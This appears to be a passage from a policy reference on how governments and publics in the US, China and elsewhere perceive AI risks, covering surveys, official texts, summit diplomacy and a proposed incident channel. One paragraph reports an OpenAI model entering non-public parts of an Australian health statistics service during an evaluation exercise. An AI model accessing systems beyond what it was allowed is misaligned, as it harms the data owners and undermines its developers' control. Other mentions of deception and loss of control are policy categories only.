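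Chinese respondents gave their highest risk score, 38, to the United States. The highest score for any risk was 53 among Indian respondents and 67 among American respondents. Chinese respondents gave AI a low score, but they also gave low scores to pandemics, food shortages and nuclear weapons. Either they feel safer in general or they are less willing to tell a pollster that their country is in danger.

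Comparing how each public ranks its risks avoids some of this problem. Since 2021, concern about AI and robots has risen relative to other concerns in both groups, by 12 places in the G7's combined ranking and by five in the other four countries' combined ranking. The combined ranking doesn't show how much of the five-place rise came from China.

The Munich researchers warn that people in autocracies may not feel free to express their views. Chinese officials who promote AI as an economic engine may also be silencing pessimists, according to The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026). Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. Censorship could lower the level of worry recorded in polls because people hide their concerns, or because they rarely hear criticism and sincerely worry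 less. A poll can't separate these effects, and the second is a real difference in perception even if censorship caused it. Worry about AI is not itself forbidden, since President Xi has warned that AI must not "spiral out of control".

Apparent enthusiasm for AI can also come from fear. Asterisk points out that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and argues that in such a population optimism and fear can look the same. A worker who rushes to learn the latest AI tools may be excited about them or afraid of losing a job to someone who learned them first, and in either case might tell Edelman that they embrace greater use of AI.

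Pew also used different survey methods in different countries, interviewing Indians face to face, most Europeans by phone and Americans through a standing panel. People may give more positive answers to an interviewer, which could account for part of the gap between India's 19% and America's 50%. The Munich researchers used online panels in every country. Quotas make such a panel match the population on age, income and education, but it still leaves out Indians who are never online.

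Translation adds further doubt. Corvino and Li found no literal Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI" and used the common phrase for "frontier AI" instead. "Concerned" may also be a stronger word in one language than in another. But four surveys with different wording found a gap of 34 to 43 points, so translation alone is unlikely to explain it. Censorship is harder to rule out because it affects all four surveys.

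### Elite students

Corvino and Li's own survey comes closer to the people who may one day make Chinese policy. In April 2024, they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two leading universities, through message boards open only to current students. They borrowed many questions from American polls of 2022 and 2023, so the Chinese and American answers can be compared.

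| View | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months on large AI systems | 35% | 51% to 61% |
| Want government to regulate AI | 85% | 55% to 82% |
| Have little or no worry about AI's effects on their own lives | 49% | 72% |
| Think AI could threaten humanity | 17% | 44% |
| Expect AI to become smarter than humans | 50% | 67% |

The students were much less worried than Americans about extinction, but more worried about AI's effect on daily life. The direction of the asymmetry therefore depends on which question a researcher asks. Respondents in both countries ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. The comparison is imperfect because it sets elite students beside adults of all ages and some of the wording differs. The 44% combines Americans who thought AI was "very" or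 "somewhat" likely to cause extinction, and another American poll that asked about fixed periods got lower figures.

Most of the students (61%) disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed. Yet 64% rejected the idea that AI could threaten the human race. At least 24% must therefore have considered cooperation necessary for safety without seeing AI as a threat to humanity. They may have had other dangers in mind, such as surveillance, which the students ranked as AI's most worrying risk.

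However, the students gave up nothing by endorsing cooperation, and their answer matched their government's position. They were anonymous, but to get paid they had to give their account names on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities could have affected answers to the two political questions, on regulation and on cooperation. The students also took the survey two years before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the newer polls that include China ask about AI's benefits in general, not about extinction.

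### What experts tell interviewers and each other

*How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, draws on interviews with experts outside government. The interviewees in both countries had similar safety priorities and a similar understanding of open-source AI, including the danger that malicious users could remove safeguards. They favored closer collaboration but described obstacles to it.

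Later policy fits that picture reasonably well. Britain tolerates open models and China promotes them, so neither government has acted as if the danger outweighed the benefits. But experts who accept an interview about working with foreigners are likely to favor cooperation, so the interviews show that agreement between specialists is possible, not that it is common.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by Chinese and American scientists, company leaders and officials. They searched for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" in each language and prioritized senior people. They found similar fears in both countries. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. A Chinese standards committee told companies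 to be careful with models that can deceive humans or copy themselves. In Washington, Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

This similarity is largely due to how Wasil and Durgin chose the statements. They looked for people who recognized extreme risks, and they did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. Such a search would find agreement between almost any two countries that have some worried scientists. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge these limits, and describe the Chinese scholars concerned about existential risk as an influential minority.

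Some people appear in several kinds of evidence. Wasil and Durgin list a statement by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, under the United States because he testified to the Senate. He also signed joint statements with Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and leads the International AI Safety Report. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University appears among the Chinese voices and also signed a joint statement. A reader who counts each document separately will overestimate how many experts agree.

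Experts have continued to meet since then. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, describes Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts or former officials who do not formally represent their governments. Participants discuss loss of control, AI-enabled hacking, biological weapons and how each side uses the same terms. Xiao has observed that many experts on both sides have similar concerns. Xiao takes part in this kind of work and argues for more of it, so this is informed testimony rather than a neutral count. It suggests that by 2026 experts needed to spend more time working out what each side meant by the dangers than persuading each other that they exist.

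### Comparing official documents

The most systematic comparison of official texts is by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They gathered 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, draft laws and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and labeled 430 passages by risk and governance method.

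Two of the researchers then independently judged whether the countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled differences by discussion. The overlap was strong for unreliable systems and for users who get too little information about the AI they use. It was moderate for bias, opaque models, weak cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak for privacy. Views on how to govern AI overlapped less than views on its risks. The moderate rating for dangerous capabilities covers several different results:

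| Danger | Common ground | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Texts from both countries mention AI's possible role | American texts go further into how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do. A Chinese state-linked institute files hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography |
| Hacking | Officials in both countries worry about AI that can attack computers | American officials also worry about helping adversaries |
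| Persuasion | Little | American companies treat it as a dangerous capability, while Chinese regulators focus on algorithms that could mobilize the public |
| Loss of control | Some concern about AI that copies itself or evades oversight | American authors discuss it far more |

The ratings measure whether the two sides understand a risk in the same way, not how likely or harmful either government thinks it is. Official concern can easily appear and disappear. According to a drafting history quoted in the paper, in 2024 the Chinese standards committee, TC260, added chemical and biological weapons to a draft safety standard, then removed them from a later version.

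The Chinese and American texts also come from different kinds of authors. Companies wrote 48% of the Chinese passages but only 12% of the American ones, while the federal executive branch wrote 85% of the American passages. Much of the study therefore compares what Chinese companies wrote with what the Biden administration wrote. The researchers explain that Chinese companies publish long policy papers and influence national standards, but concerns expressed by the internet company Tencent are not evidence of what the Communist Party leadership fears. The researchers did not calculate how consistently different people would have labeled the same passages, so the line between strong and moderate overlap depends on their judgment.

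### Official texts since 2024

The American side of that comparison relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues see continuity in several areas, such as chip controls and standard-setting, but a sharp change in language. Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

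A US executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government up to 30 days of access to advanced models before release. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the framework as built around cybersecurity.

Official texts seldom rank risks explicitly. The next table therefore shows priorities inferred from what each text lists first or is organized around. These inferences are open to dispute.

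| State | Text or position | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan, 2025 | Losing the race |
| United States | Executive order, June 2026 | AI-enabled hacking |
| China | TC260 security requirements for generative AI, 2024 | Content that threatens the political system or national unity |
| European Union | Code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | No single risk: lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
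| India | Approach described by GCSP, 2026 | Lack of access to the most advanced models |

The single priority in China's entry can mislead, because official concern there now covers powerful models as well as political content. The TC260 requirements list incitement to overthrow the socialist system first among the main risks, as Wasil and Durgin's extracts show. The same document also warns companies about models that can deceive people or copy themselves. A newer TC260 framework has a separate tier for the most advanced systems, according to GCSP, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

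Military texts are harder to compare. Wasil and Durgin leave military uses of AI to future research, Siddiqui and colleagues mainly discuss passages from civil agencies and companies, and neither study covers India. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The clearest sign of a shared military fear is the understanding between the United States and China that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But Corvino and Li note that China considers AI crucial for gaining military advantage and is already building it into air defense. American strategy documents describe AI leadership in much the same way. Both militaries can therefore fear an accident and still consider falling behind the more pressing danger.

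### Agreement on words or on danger

GCSP argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on AI's most catastrophic risks even though they agree on little else. The four risks it identifies are attacks on critical infrastructure and other computer systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. It also says governments are settling on similar criteria for which models need scrutiny. South Korean and Chinese texts both refer to models trained with around 10²⁶ calculations, and an American draft bill would set a comparable threshold.

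Siddiqui and colleagues found almost the reverse two years earlier, with the strongest agreement on everyday matters such as reliability and only moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities. Views may have converged since 2024, as models became much better at hacking and officials in both Washington and Beijing grew more worried about it. But the findings also differ because Siddiqui and colleagues compared how the two countries describe a risk, while the GCSP essay largely counts which risks appear.

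Some of the essay's examples are also not government positions, including a testing framework from the Shanghai AI Lab, another from the Emirati company G42, and an American bill that was still a discussion draft. The essay presents the four risks as undisputed but then calls loss of control the most debated of them. It appeared shortly before the launch of a report proposing an international compact on the same risks, and it reads as an argument for that compact.

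Other observers think the two sides agree on the list of risks but disagree on almost everything that follows from it. According to Lawfare, the obstacles to cooperation include differences in how the two sides define AI threats, deep mistrust and fear of losing the race. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* describes "competing threat perceptions" and proposes talks on terminology because different concepts cause misunderstandings.

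The disagreement about urgency is hard to measure, partly because some governments may have no settled estimate to compare. In 2024, four American senators who had led a working group on AI asked congressional committees to determine how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. If Congress had not yet formed a view, it makes little sense to rank its estimate above or below the Chinese government's.

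The sources disagree more clearly about what causes the risk. American officials worry about what "countries of concern" might do with AI, as shown by an order restricting investment that Siddiqui and colleagues quote. Xiao blames talk of a race for making each side treat the other's precautions as hostile, and worries most that a malfunction will look like an attack. An American official following the reasoning of the investment order would want to keep technology out of Chinese hands, while a Chinese official who agreed with Xiao would want a hotline and would see the American restrictions as part of the danger.

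States also differ in the remedies they favor. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, supports an international institution under the United Nations and calls for sharing AI on open-source terms, while a 2024 US Senate bill proposed a coalition of "like-minded countries". India's 2025 guidelines on AI governance include the principle of "innovation over restraint". The European Union has binding rules, while the United States has chosen a voluntary framework. All four could sign a statement about catastrophic risk without changing these positions.

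The evidence suggests that the powers agree on which dangers exist but not on how to rank them or what causes them. Even this limited agreement is useful, because governments that recognize the same danger can at least test for it together. The extent of agreement also affects whether perception explains what states do. If the powers truly agree about the danger and still cannot cooperate, then distrust, interests or position in the AI race must explain most of the failure. If they disagree mainly about who causes the danger, perception may matter a great deal, but it is hard to tell apart from distrust. A government that sees its rival as the main source of AI risk would give the same interview answers as one that simply distrusts its rival.

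### Whether shared science has narrowed the gap

Shared scientific assessments could give governments a common starting point. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest International AI Safety Report, and Xiao uses it to argue that hacking and biological misuse deserve particular attention from both China and the United States. This is a modest success, because a Chinese scholar can cite the report to an American audience without appearing to repeat either government's position.

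There is less sign that the report has changed what governments believe. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and Vance dismissed hand-wringing about safety less than two weeks later. The timing shows that a government can have the evidence and still set its priorities on other grounds, though it doesn't prove that the report had no influence.

Even a report that everyone accepted could, like joint testing, only narrow disputes about how likely the risks are. It could not settle whether a government should fear AI-built weapons more than political unrest or defeat by a rival. Scientists also cannot yet estimate the risk precisely enough for some decisions. In the moratorium model, a difference of one percentage point in a lagging state's estimate of the risk can determine whether it joins a pause, and surveyed AI researchers disagree by far more than that.

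In 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members. Its wider membership could help persuade governments that regard safety reports as a Western project. Corvino and Li mention observers who see talk of AI doom as a preoccupation of rich countries, or even as an attempt to hold back the Global South. The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so it can address disputes about evidence but not about remedies. It is too new for anyone to know whether it has changed a government's estimate of AI risk.

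Demonstrations of what AI can do have probably influenced officials more than assessments have. The American controls on Mythos and the Chinese proposal on malware technology both followed displays of AI's skill at hacking. Loss of control is much harder to demonstrate safely, which may be why official views on it remain less settled than on any other danger. Researchers could test whether demonstrations have more influence by asking officials in several countries for their risk estimates before and after they read an assessment, and again before and after they watch a model break into a test network.

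## The diplomatic record

Governments seldom publish their own estimates of AI risk, but they publish some of what they agree to, and reporters can see whom they send to talks. These choices are only a rough measure of how much a government wants to cooperate, because it may sign a text that requires nothing of it, or reject one because it requires too little of others.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

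American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the North American department of China's foreign ministry, led the Chinese one. Washington wanted to exchange views on technical risks, while Beijing's choice of leader suggested that it saw AI as one more issue in a troubled relationship. The mismatch was only partial, because the Chinese delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries.

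The two sides issued no joint statement. The US said its delegation raised China's misuse of AI. China said its delegation objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Each government blamed the other, which fits the view that they disagreed about who causes the danger, but fits equally well with the simpler explanation that China objected because chip controls cost its companies money. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

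Six months later, at a meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, along with a promise to develop military AI prudently. The nuclear statement is the clearest case in the record of a shared commitment on a specific danger. It required very little of either government, because neither is known to have planned to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch.

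The time the United States and China took to reach agreement is harder to explain by their perceptions of risk. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. This unrelated dispute closed one forum in which the two governments might have discussed the danger of an automated launch, even though they could agree about that danger.

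### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. The main result of the visit was a phrase for what they agreed to build, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). An analysis by Fudan University's center for AI governance (2026) credits the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would accomplish.

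Each side then described the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for Washington on both AI and trade with China, told a New York audience on June 23 that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). According to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026, *美财长大放厥词*), he added that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was in the lead. A month later, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were arguing the opposite, that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race.

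Fear of AI itself plays no part in either explanation. Both could be tactical, since a negotiator gains by presenting the other side as the one that needs a deal. But Bessent's ranking of the risks is consistent with the American AI Action Plan, and a government that ranks them this way will want talks that preserve its lead.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. The Chinese account of the meeting, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is a report on trade with a single sentence about AI at the end. China's commerce ministry later called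 the meeting the first dialogue on AI held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

He Lifeng far outranks Yang Tao, so China had sent a much more senior official than in Geneva. He Lifeng was in New York to negotiate tariffs, and at the Washington summit that followed, the leaders extended a trade truce by two months. A Chinese government that wanted the truce had a reason to accept an American proposal on AI that required little of it. The choice of a more senior official could also mean that Beijing had become more worried about AI, which would be reasonable after the hacking abilities that models had displayed that summer.

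Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the talks ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. In separate statements, both governments then said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in the autumn, and set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported that, according to the Chinese statement, the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

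China accepted the channel even though it got no discussion of chips, which had been its main complaint in Geneva. This is modest evidence that China valued the channel for its own sake, or valued the summit enough not to spoil it.

### What Shenzhen added

On November 19, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In a speech the week before, Bessent had set out American hopes, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarized as shared testing methods and a direct way to raise the alarm about serious incidents. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision in which AI plays a part (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

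China's official account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account attributes this to Xi alone and mentions neither an agreement on military decisions nor the incident channel.

The next table compares what each government reported from September to November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.

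| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Matters for discussion | Risks and benefits; Bessent adds testing methods, checks before release and human authority over important decisions | Risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | A direct way to give swift notice of a serious incident involving either side's models | A channel for AI incidents |
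| Human control, November | Presidents agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

The United States and China had a small disagreement over what to call the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

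The difference over military decisions matters more. Bessent's version, if both governments accept it, goes well beyond the Lima sentence, which covers only nuclear weapons. A rule that humans must take part in every military decision would affect air defense and drones, where both armed forces already use AI. But Bessent's wording shifted during the interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and then to the launch of major operations. Under the last version, a commander could still let software choose individual targets. Until the two governments publish the same wording, it is safest to assume that they agree on the principle but have not settled what it covers.

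Trump used the same summit to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The record suggests that the United States and China both want cooperation, but of different kinds. The United States has proposed narrow arrangements between the two governments and rejected global ones. China has called for broad cooperation, preferably through the United Nations, but has put few specific commitments in writing. Because China is behind in AI, it also has a reason to sound worried whether or not it is, so Xi's speeches do not establish which government is more afraid.

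### An alarm without a threshold

By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what the other side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of November 17, they had not announced a separate date for the next round of the dialogue. The official accounts of Shenzhen did not provide these details. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

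A recent case shows how hard the threshold is to set. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. An official worried about loss of control would want to know about this at once, because the model went somewhere its developers had not intended, while one worried about attacks on infrastructure might see a minor intrusion with no victims. A government that puts political stability first might want alerts about a flood of faked videos before an election, which American officials might not regard as an incident.

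Differences in perceived risk are most likely to make cooperation harder when governments decide which AI warnings to share. Two governments can set up a hotline without agreeing on what they fear, but they cannot write instructions for the person who answers it until they agree. A low threshold for warnings would bury the real ones under trivial ones and require each side to disclose more about its models. A high threshold would exclude the early signs that make a hotline useful.

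Better definitions would not solve the channel's other problem, which is that a warning can reveal a state's capabilities to its rival. In Ding's model, confidential warnings work better than public ones because the rival does not see them, but here the rival receives them. If the most advanced American model did something alarming, a prompt alert would show Beijing what that model could do. Washington might still send the alert if the incident threatened Chinese systems, because Beijing could otherwise mistake the incident for an attack. It would be tempted to wait if the accident happened inside a laboratory.

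The channel would be easier to use if it at first covered only incidents that cross a border or affect military systems, nuclear facilities or power grids, and if alerts could describe the effects without describing the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could slow even those.

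### A warning that sounds like containment

Warnings from industry can meet the same distrust as official ones. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, critics in the United States warned that intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. A country that is behind in AI could have the same suspicion, and Amodei's earlier writing gives it some grounds.

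In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use that lead to secure military superiority, then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its aims. In January 2025, he argued for strong controls on chip exports to China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A reader in Beijing who read only the September appeal would see an American executive asking the industry to slow down, but someone who read all three could conclude that he wanted to stop the race while the United States was winning it.

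Chinese commentators were already suspicious of Washington's request for AI talks before Amodei's appeal. In July, those quoted by Asia Times predicted that Washington would follow the request with tighter controls on China.

In the moratorium model, this suspicion can be reasonable. The calculation here is original to this reference and uses the earlier settings. With a capability gap of 0.1, a laggard that joins a pause has a 27% chance of eventually winning. If chip controls stay in force during the pause and widen the gap to 0.3, that chance drops to about 5%. If the laggard instead raced at once, at the present gap, its expected payoff would be 0.23 − 0.15C, where C is its perceived cost of losing control. It would therefore prefer the pause only if its C were above about 1.2. If the gap stayed at 0.1, even a laggard with no fear of losing control would prefer a joint pause to a joint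 race, although it would still be tempted to cheat.

A proposal to pause can be both a sincere safety measure for the state that makes it and a lasting defeat for the state that receives it, depending on what happens to chips during the pause. A warning about danger does not address that issue. The calculation assumes that the laggard could race before the controls took effect, so it overstates how attractive racing is to a country already held back by controls. It still suggests that an American proposal to slow down would be more believable if its terms stopped the gap from growing, such as through limits on new American data centers that Chinese inspectors could check.

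Amodei might reply that the two positions are consistent, because the leader can slow down safely only if its lead is large enough. In the model, a larger gap does make the frontrunner more willing to pause, but it also makes the laggard harder to bring in, so a policy that makes the frontrunner more cautious can make the laggard less so.

### Who signed what

The effects of fear, rivalry and trade are hard to separate with only two states to compare. Declarations and votes provide more cases. The table lists texts from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), texts from summits on AI in general, and UN General Assembly resolutions.

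| Text | United States | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained | For | For |
| UN resolution 78/265 on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
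| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 79/239 on military AI, December 2024 | For | For | For | For |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | Declined | Endorsed | Declined | Endorsed |
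| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

None of these texts is binding. The two consensus resolutions of 2024 also cover only civilian AI. The United States drafted the first and China drafted the second. Each co-sponsored the other's resolution as a gesture of goodwill, but this did not require either country to change its policy.

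The military texts have lost support. About 60 states endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 attending endorsed its successor in A Coruña, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments there faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries did not.

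In September 2024, China declined to endorse the Blueprint, which included a passage on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions. Two months later, in Lima, it affirmed nearly the same principle with the United States. China's view of that danger is very unlikely to have changed so much in between. The Blueprint covered much more than nuclear weapons and came from a process led by American allies, so China may have objected to the other passages, to the forum, or to both.

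### Risk, alliance or capability

Alliances do not consistently explain these choices. Until the end of 2024, Britain and France endorsed all four of the summit texts that the United States endorsed, while China endorsed two of them. On the three texts since January 2025, however, Britain and China each matched the United States twice, and France matched it once. In February 2026, when the General Assembly voted on the members of its new scientific panel on AI, 117 countries voted in favor and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

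Capability alone explains states' positions no better. The two most capable states both endorsed the text from The Hague, but neither endorsed the A Coruña text three years later, although they were the two leaders both times. A reluctance to limit their own forces could explain the second decision but not the first. The United States also voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and against its successor in 2025, after a change of government but no collapse in its capability.

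Perceived risk is the hardest explanation to test, because nobody has an independent measure of what these governments fear. Public opinion is a poor substitute. Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, but their government has refused more of these texts since 2025 than Britain or France. The British and French are similarly pessimistic about AI, but their governments made opposite choices in Paris.

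The Paris case also shows that governments can refuse to sign a statement for opposite reasons. American officials objected to excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Britain refused partly because it thought the text did too little about danger, so its refusal was not evidence of low concern.

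A state can also sign a declaration without wanting joint rules. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although its delegation there rejected global governance of AI outright. Nearly 90 countries and organizations endorsed the text, more than at any earlier summit, but it appears to contain no commitment that any of them would object to.

India signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not endorse the texts on military AI from The Hague or Seoul, and it voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. Indian diplomats argued that the subject belonged under the existing UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions need consensus. India may sincerely prefer that procedure, or it may want to keep its options open because it borders two nuclear-armed rivals. It could have either motive without thinking that autonomous weapons are safe.

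A change of government in Washington explains the American record better than alliance, capability or any visible change in fear of AI. Perceived risk may still matter in a wider sense, because the Trump administration ranks losing the AI race above the dangers that the declarations describe and may have refused them for that reason. But a government that wanted only to protect American companies would have refused the same texts. Separating these explanations would require a text that slowed a state's rivals and reduced a danger without restricting the state itself, or the reverse. The summits have produced only broad texts that apply to everyone.

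### Working together without agreeing on the danger

States can sometimes cooperate without settling these disagreements. An incident channel could help both an American official who fears Chinese hacking tools and a Chinese official who fears that Washington will mistake a malfunction for an attack, because both want to know quickly what happened. Bessent defended the Shenzhen understanding on similar grounds, telling CNBC that human involvement in military operations had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

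*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger of joint work depends on the subject, whereas some officials regard any joint work on AI as a threat to national security. The paper assesses four areas of safety research by whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. The examples in the table are illustrative.

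| Area | What rivals could do together | Where the risk lies |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check what a data center is doing without seeing the model inside | Using a method could reveal sensitive details, and a flawed one could hide cheating |
| Protocols | Agree on steps for testing a model, reporting an incident or shutting down a system | Low if the steps stay general, higher if they reveal how a state protects its own systems |
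| Infrastructure | Build shared tools or secure facilities for safety work | A partner could plant a weakness or gain access to the other's systems |
| Evaluations | Compare tests of whether a model can help with hacking or weapons | The test itself may contain dangerous knowledge or show how to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and shared protocols are probably the most suitable places to start. Both can begin with published research. An engineer can study how to detect large training runs without secret information about any particular run, whereas a good test of whether a model can design a pathogen may help someone who wants to make one.

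By this standard, the American agenda for the dialogue is mixed. An incident channel consists mostly of protocols, so it is one of the safer choices. Whether sharing testing methods is safe depends on how much "methods" includes. The two governments could compare how they choose testers, record results and decide whether a model has failed, without sharing their test questions on hacking and biology. American and British officials shared far more when they tested Kimi K3, but they are close allies and the model belonged to neither country.

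Verification can also make an agreement possible when one government is not convinced that AI is dangerous, because in the earlier calculations, good enough detection can replace a side payment. A state will not trust inspection equipment that its rival designed alone, so joint research on verification would let both sides examine the method before either had to rely on it.

In practice, these areas overlap. A technique for measuring how much computing power a facility uses could help an inspector, but also an intelligence agency choosing a target. Researchers who begin with harmless protocols may end up discussing details that their governments would rather protect. Both governments would have to decide in advance what their scientists may discuss, and scientists who fear prosecution at home will say very little.

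### Is this kind of cooperation too shallow?

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what a state would otherwise have done. By that standard, the Lima sentence is shallow, and so is a channel that lets each side decide what to report.

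Shallow agreements can also do harm. A government that has signed something can tell worried voters that it is dealing with the problem. It may also read too much into its rival's signature. Kydd's theory of costly signals implies that a step reassures only if an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to take it. Any state would accept a telephone line, so American officials would be mistaken to take the channel as proof that Beijing shares their fears.

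Supporters of small steps reply that a first agreement should not be judged by its depth. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that the two governments "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. A channel for talking could matter greatly if an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other. Such events are rare, so a channel's lack of effect on daily behavior is weak evidence about its value. Joint work on verification also changes no behavior at first, but deeper agreements may be impossible without it.

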